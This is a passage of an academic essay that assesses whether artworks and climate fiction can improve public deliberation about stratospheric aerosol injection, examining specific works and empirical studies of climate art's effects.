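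Roeser and colleagues say that this proposal needs further work, and the comparison with Otto suggests why. Otto carries his notebook everywhere and trusts it without checking, whereas someone who has seen a film once cannot consult it as readily and should not trust it without checking. A film may extend what people can imagine, but they know more only if what they imagine is true, or at least a real possibility. Calling art an aid to thinking is safer, and it is all the fourth premise requires.

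### White hats

Boo Chapple's interactive project has the most direct link to geoengineering of the paper's visual examples. As Roeser and colleagues describe it, the project plays on a suggestion that a white layer over the earth could reflect sunlight, although this idea concerns the earth's surface and not the stratosphere. Chapple asked people to wear white hats and discuss what such technologies would do and whether they were desirable.

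The hats could not cool the planet because they would cover too little of it. Eight billion hats, each covering a tenth of a square metre, would cover 800 square kilometres, roughly the area of New York City. So their value has to come from what the wearers think and say. Wearing one makes the physical principle easy to grasp and turns a spectator into a participant, which a diagram in an expert report does not do.

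But a hat differs from SAI in the most morally important ways. The wearer chooses it, gets the shade and can take it off at any time. A discussion leader could ask what would change if a stranger chose the hat and removing it was dangerous. Roeser and colleagues do not report what Chapple's participants said, so we can't tell whether they discussed these differences.

Mari Keski-Korsu's *Albedo Dreams* has a similar limit. Since 2012 she has explored how citizens could alter the climate themselves, according to We Make Money Not Art's *Albedo Dreams. Experiments in DIY climate manipulation*. She drew on research at Concordia University into white roofs and pale pavements. Although the work is openly about geoengineering, painting one's own roof raises few of the questions about consent that are most troubling about SAI.

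### Drifters

The Dutch duo Studio Drift (Lonneke Gordijn and Ralph Nauta) made the twelve-minute film *Drifters* with Sil van der Woerd in the Scottish Highlands. Concrete blocks rise from a lake, move more and more like a flock of birds and finally join into a single mass. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the blocks can symbolise geoengineering, which would protect nature while also dominating it. The blocks eventually cover the sky, which Roeser and colleagues compare to a society locked into a technology with no way back.

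The artists describe the film differently. Studio Drift's *Drifters Film* presents the blocks as searching for their origin and destination, and raises the question of whether an individual can escape the collective. The description mentions a tension between humanity and nature, which gives the Delft interpretation some support, but it does not mention the climate or geoengineering. The Stedelijk Museum (2018) in Amsterdam, which premiered the film, also emphasised the individual and the group, and added that the duo's work draws attention to the effects of fast innovation "without judging".

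Other descriptions of the duo's work are more cheerful than the Delft one. Ingeborg de Roode, the Stedelijk's curator, said in Wallpaper's *Drones flock, concrete hovers and lamps bloom* that Studio Drift uses technology "in a positive and poetic way". *Studio Drift*, the Amos Rex museum's introduction to a 2019 exhibition, calls *Drifter*, a related installation of a single floating block, "a utopian vision".

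A work can mean more than its makers intended, so Roeser and colleagues are entitled to their interpretation, but the same blocks could just as easily stand for mass housing or social media. The paper also cites McKinnon's work on lock-in when discussing the film, so the idea did not have to come from the blocks. *Drifters* may make lock-in more vivid to someone already thinking about SAI, but it is unlikely to make anyone else think of SAI.

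It is also unclear whether the film meets the condition that Roeser and Steinert set. Studio Drift wants viewers to reconsider their relationship with their surroundings, including the built environment. That could involve thinking critically about technology, but the artists do not describe this as their aim.

### The Road and Florida

Roeser and colleagues name Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and Lauren Groff's *Florida* as dystopian climate fiction that shows "the ultimate implications of our choices", but that description fits neither book well.

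In *The Road* (2006), a father and son walk through a burnt, freezing America where almost nothing grows. McCarthy mentions a flash of light and some distant concussions but never names the cause, so readers cannot tell whether human choices led to the disaster. The world is also cold because ash hides the sun, so it resembles, if anything, an extreme excess of the shading that SAI would provide rather than greenhouse warming. A discussion group could explore that comparison but would have to draw it themselves.

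*Florida* (2018) is a collection of eleven short stories, set mostly in the present or the recent past. In "Eyewall", a woman sits out a hurricane at home, where dead men from her life visit her. Several of the stories mix dread about the climate with worries about marriage and children. This mixture may help readers examine their emotions more than a story about a catastrophe would, because they can ask how much of a character's dread is about the weather. The book itself addresses climate change but not geoengineering.

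Roeser and colleagues value climate fiction partly because it can motivate people to change how they live, but that is different from helping them judge stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A reader terrified by a fictional ruined world may decide to fly less, or may welcome any technology that might prevent such a future. The novelist Amitav Ghosh, whom they also cite, argued in 2016 that more writers should engage with climate change, but more climate fiction would not necessarily lead people to think more about SAI.

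### Two novels about SAI

Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) depicts SAI directly. It opens with a heatwave in India that kills millions of people, and follows an aid worker who survives it. In Prospect's retelling of the plot, India then sends up aircraft to begin SAI without other countries' agreement, and justifies this as self-defence after the world has failed to cut emissions. Global temperatures fall by about one degree.

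Horton and Keith state in general terms the moral claim of people who may die without the cooling, and Robinson makes it vivid. A reader who thought it obviously wrong for one country to act alone may come to doubt that, which is the broadening of perspective Roeser and colleagues have in mind. But much of the persuasion also comes from the order of events, because after such an opening anyone who objects to the flights can look indifferent to the dead.

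The plot also makes some of the hardest questions easier. The country that decides to spray has itself suffered, so Robinson has less reason to dwell on people whose rains might fail because of someone else's programme. And because the spraying lasts months instead of generations, termination shock is not the central danger.

Neal Stephenson's *Termination Shock* (2021) explores these questions more fully. A Texan billionaire builds a giant gun that fires sulphur into the stratosphere, with no international mandate. Low-lying places such as the Netherlands and Venice stand to gain. India fears for the monsoon in Punjab and sends people to sabotage the gun. The plot centres on legitimacy and unequal regional effects, with much less attention to the urgent claim of people dying from heat. The leading characters include a billionaire and a queen, so readers see the politics largely from the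 perspective of powerful people.

Readers can also take a different message from a novel than its title suggests. Luke Iseman founded Make Sunsets in 2022 after reading a science fiction novel about a billionaire who tries solar geoengineering, according to an account from the University of Chicago. He later filled balloons with helium and sulphur dioxide in a car park near Silicon Valley. Iseman has named *Termination Shock* as the novel, and he took it as encouragement even though its title refers to a danger of the technology.

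A discussion group that read both novels would encounter more of the relevant values than a group that read only one. Its members could also point to an event in either novel, ask whether climate science supports it, and say whose losses the author left out. Viewers of *Drifters* would have to agree that the film was about SAI before they could do the same.

### The same ideas applied to AI

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, apply this approach to the risks of AI. They argue that values are based on human needs, and emotions on values. People need relationships, for example, so they value trust and respond emotionally to signs of it. They conclude that AI, which has no such needs, cannot genuinely reason from human values and should not replace people in morally sensitive decisions. One can object that a system might apply values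 accurately without having any. Having needs also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since people built racist assumptions into the Dutch benefits system that Danielsen and Roeser discuss.

Danielsen and Roeser use Toril Johannessen's audio play *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017) to prompt reflection. In the play, a scientist called Mx and a language model write about a future in which people see without eyes and everyone sees the same thing. Danielsen and Roeser think listeners may fear losing something central to being human, and so notice what they value. They acknowledge that the play's link to particular AI technologies is their own interpretation.

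The claim about what AI lacks and the claim about what art does for people are independent. Someone could learn from the play, or learn nothing from it, whether or not they think AI can reason well about human values.

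## Whether art improves deliberation

Roeser and colleagues say art can move people, motivate them to cut their emissions, and help them deliberate better about geoengineering. The paper shifts between these effects within a few sentences, but the fourth premise depends on better deliberation. People deliberate well about SAI when they notice whose interests are at stake and take seriously the case against their own view.

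Art that motivates people can also make them deliberate less well. Suppose a film about a drowned coastal town persuades viewers that the only decent response is to fly less and eat less meat. The film has succeeded as a campaign, but at a later meeting about SAI, its viewers may regard the technology as an excuse for people who refuse to change, and give little thought to whether emission cuts will come soon enough for people already dying in heatwaves. Conversely, a work that presented the case for SAI fairly might weaken its audience's resolve to cut emissions, which is Gardiner's worry about the technology itself.

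A work that encourages emissions cuts can take sides in this debate even though almost everyone in it wants emissions to fall, because supporters and critics of SAI disagree about how far the world can rely on those cuts. Under Roeser and Pesch's own guidelines, nobody may decide the outcome of a public meeting beforehand. The organisers of a meeting on SAI would break that rule if they chose a film because it changes how people live, though a campaign group is free to do so.

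### Manipulation, independence and the choice of artists

Roeser and colleagues admit that techno-art can mislead people or be used to manipulate them. They point out that every other form of insight has the same weakness, and propose involving several artists with complementary views.

Comparing different works deals with one-sidedness better than with manipulation. A group that reads about Robinson's heatwave and Stephenson's sabotaged gun has two sets of sympathies to compare. But if both works manipulate their readers, the group may follow the more skilful writer or split into two camps. Art is also harder to challenge than an expert's report, because people can ask where a report's figures came from but have no similar question to ask about a film's music. A discussion leader would have to help, perhaps by asking how viewers would have felt if the film had opened with a failed harvest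 instead of a heatwave.

Artists who work inside laboratories may lose their independence, because they need the equipment and the scientists' help. In their 2019 essay, Roeser and Steinert propose "artistic parallel research", in which artists work alongside a research project and ethicists act as a check. This safeguard is adequate only if the ethicists do not depend on the same host. If a start-up that hoped to sell particles to governments paid both the artist and the ethicist, both would have a reason to soften their criticism of it. Outside funding and a right to exhibit without the company's approval would be better protection.

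Much techno-art also reflects a Western outlook. This is a serious limitation when a technology's worst side effects might fall on countries that depend on the monsoon. Robinson and Stephenson are both American, although both give India a large part in the plot. Inviting artists from more countries would extend the proposal about complementary views and probably add fears and hopes that Western artists miss. It would not give those countries a say, because artists have no mandate to speak for others, such as a novelist from Punjab for its farmers.

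Art also needs an audience willing to engage with it. Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 American readers of 19 works of climate fiction and found them younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who do not read it. Roeser accepted in the 2020 symposium that art helps only in the right setting, but a public meeting should not select people for their interest in art. If people who enjoy discussing installations talk more and the others fall silent, art will make the meeting less fair.

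None of these replies settles who would choose the artists. Roeser and colleagues suggest that governments, advisory boards, research organisations and NGOs could all use techno-art in public dialogue, but any of these may already have a view on SAI. Supporters and opponents could each nominate an artist, which would stop the organiser from favouring one side. But each side would probably choose an artist whose work is persuasive, and neither would have a reason to put forward an ambiguous work that might help people think. It might be better for randomly selected participants to choose from an open call and publish their reasons.

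### The studies the paper cites

Roeser, Taebi and Doorn mention four earlier studies only briefly. Anthony Leiserowitz (2006) reported a national survey that asked Americans what first came to mind when they heard "global warming", and how good or bad that association felt. The answers helped predict how serious people thought the risk was and which policies they supported. But the respondents were describing their own mental images and had not been shown any art.

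Alexa Spence and Nick Pidgeon (2010) gave students information about climate change that stressed either the benefits of cutting emissions or the losses from failing to cut them. Students who read about benefits came to favour cutting emissions more, while those who read about losses felt more fear and remembered more of the information. This is mainly a warning for deliberation, because it shows that presentation can shift people's attitudes when the facts stay the same.

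In an online survey, Catherine Mobley and colleagues (2010) found that people who had read *Walden*, *A Sand County Almanac* and *Silent Spring* behaved in more environmentally responsible ways. But people who care about nature are also more likely to read such books, so the survey can't show that reading changed anyone. The books are also non-fiction. Sean Low (2017) wrote about foresight scenarios for methods that reflect sunlight. Of the four studies, only his is about geoengineering, and it did not test the effect of art.

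### Two short stories

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on the effects of reading climate fiction. The experiment used two short stories, Paolo Bacigalupi's dystopian "The Tamarisk Hunter" and Helen Simpson's realist "In-Flight Entertainment". The readers were Americans from the "Concerned" and "Cautious" groups, two of the six into which a Yale research programme sorts the public by views on global warming. The experiment therefore left out people who dismiss the problem and those most alarmed by it.

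Either story made readers more worried about global warming and more inclined to believe that it would cause disasters and poverty and harm them personally. Many of these effects depended on how absorbed readers felt in the story. A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*. The researchers expect novels and repeated exposure to have longer-lasting effects.

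A fading effect matters less for a meeting than for a campaign, because participants could read the story on the morning of the meeting. But Roeser and colleagues want deliberation to continue for as long as SAI does, so organisers would have to keep supplying new works. The larger problem is that increased worry counted as evidence in the experiment that the story had worked, whether or not readers had become better at weighing one danger against another. Schneider-Mayerson's earlier survey also suggests that most climate fiction leads readers to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions, which he thinks could be counterproductive.

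### Visitors to climate art in Paris

In *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?*, Sommer and Klöckner (2019) surveyed 874 visitors to 37 artworks in Paris during the UN climate summit of December 2015. They sorted the works into four groups by the emotions visitors reported. Dark works about death and destruction produced the most anxiety and guilt but did not make visitors reflect more. The group that contained all the participatory works, in which visitors painted or wrote something, scored lowest on reflection. The group that most inspired visitors and made them reflect had only three works, which showed the beauty of nature and offered solutions.

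Sommer and Klöckner's results are discouraging for two of the Delft paper's examples, because *The Road* is a dark story of destruction and Chapple's white hats are participatory. But the results are only a first indication, since the researchers questioned about 24 people per work, did not select them at random, and chose the grouping that was easiest to interpret.

In *Visual art inspired by climate change*, Klöckner and Sommer (2021) analysed the survey again, using 883 questionnaires to compare individual visitors. Visitors who reported stronger emotions, positive or negative, also reported more reflection, and those who reflected more gave climate policy a higher priority. The link between reflection and policy priority was stronger among visitors with less interest in the environment. Art may therefore have the most effect on people who are not already interested in the subject. But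 the policy question had only four possible answers, and visitors with a strong interest may already have favoured one near the top, which would have left little room for reflection to raise their answer.

Klöckner and Sommer also use "reflection" in a narrow sense. They measured it by how far visitors agreed with six statements, such as that the work made them think about climate change or about their own effect on the environment. A visitor could agree strongly with all six without having considered any argument against their own view.

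The works differed in the emotions and reflection they prompted but not measurably in visitors' support for climate policy. If art were changing people's views on policy, we would expect some works to do so more than others. With so few visitors per work, the survey could have missed a small difference. But people who already support climate policy may also be more inclined to say that a work about the climate made them think. Klöckner and Sommer controlled for visitors' interest in the environment but not for their politics. The sample was also unusual, since 84% said they loved or liked art and 71% had a university degree. Visitors answered on the spot, so the survey gives no evidence of a lasting effect.

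### A painting with a graph in it

Nan Li and colleagues (2023) ran controlled experiments with Diane Burko's painting *Summer Heat, 2020*. Mahon (2023), in *Art that integrates data visualizations can help bridge the US political divide*, describes the painting's motifs of wildfires and melting glaciers, which overlap with maps that seem to drip over a graph of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Li's team compared two artworks with two ordinary graphs of the same data. The artworks were the original painting and a version edited to include a detailed graph, and the ordinary graphs were one detailed and one simplified.

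The participants were 671 American adults. According to slides from CIMSS (2023), a research institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 319 people in one experiment looked at an image, reflected on what they had seen and felt, and then saw the image again in an Instagram post. In the other experiment, 352 people saw only the post. The art produced stronger positive emotions than the graphs, and participants found both equally credible. When participants reflected first, the art also appeared to reduce political division over how relevant climate change was, whereas ordinary graphs could increase it.

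This is the most helpful result for Roeser and colleagues, who want public deliberation to begin from shared values. Opponents who agree that a problem matters can begin from that agreement. The result also suggests that organisers should give people time to think about a work before discussing it. In The Art Newspaper (2023), Li and colleagues suggest that the emotional experience may lead viewers to reassess data that contradict their beliefs, much as Roeser would expect. However, the participants reflected alone and did not have to answer anyone who disagreed with them. People who agree that climate change is relevant can still disagree completely about SAI.

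Perhaps these studies measure the wrong effect of art. *Between Fact and Fabrication* notes that evaluations of particular works have found them too conceptual to make audiences reliably more receptive to climate science. It argues that researchers should not judge art by the same criteria as other science communication, because art lets people try out attitudes to the environment instead of simply giving them facts. Trying out attitudes is closer to what the fourth premise needs, but a test would then have to examine how people use those attitudes when they deliberate.

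### Public deliberation without art

How much art could add depends on how well people deliberate without it. In *Public conceptions of justice in climate engineering*, McLaren, Parkhill and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the transcripts of four day-long workshops held in Birmingham, Cardiff, Glasgow and Norwich in 2012, each with 11 members of the public. Facilitators described four techniques, including SAI, and encouraged participants to raise questions and explain their reasons. They introduced quotations about fairness only in the final session, so McLaren and colleagues could tell which concerns participants had raised before then.

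Justice came up in every group, often before the prompts, and participants did not need a novel to see the problems. They feared that some countries would use geoengineering as an excuse to keep polluting, and that rich countries would dump captured carbon dioxide on poor ones, as they already do with rubbish. Several objected that the companies that had profited from oil would now profit from repairing the damage. When someone in Cardiff said that Bill Gates and Richard Branson would need permission to start, another participant replied that such people have access to those in power.

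Participants said much less about uneven effects on rainfall, one of the main worries about SAI. McLaren and colleagues suspect that this unevenness is not obvious when facilitators present a technology as a remedy for rising global temperatures, and they expect that fuller information would bring out the concern. A story set in a village where the rains have failed could make the unevenness obvious, but so could a map or a few more sentences in the briefing. Art would have to do better than an improved briefing to justify its place in deliberation.

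Art might improve deliberation by widening people's sympathy. Participants who mentioned being parents were much more likely to express concern for the future in terms of their own children or grandchildren. A novel might extend that concern to strangers' grandchildren, which a map is less likely to do. But some participants spoke of a duty to every later generation without any help from art.

None of these studies tested whether art improves deliberation about geoengineering. Klöckner and Sommer cite research in which art increased engagement in group discussions, but people can be engaged and still misunderstand one another. In *Visions of AI*, Burri (2025) describes an art-based research project on AI in Germany that tried to bring art into deliberation. In a published conversation, the team members reflect on how their work contributed to deliberation. Their reflections may help others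 plan similar projects, but they are not a test of whether the public deliberated better.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could repeat the British workshops, giving some groups the standard briefing, others a briefing that also explained regional rainfall, and the rest the same additional information in a short story. They could then score the transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003. It rates, among other things, how fully speakers justify their claims and how much they respect opposing arguments. Researchers could also count how often participants considered people outside the room. If the groups that read the story were more upset but scored no better than those with the fuller briefing, the story would not have improved their deliberation.
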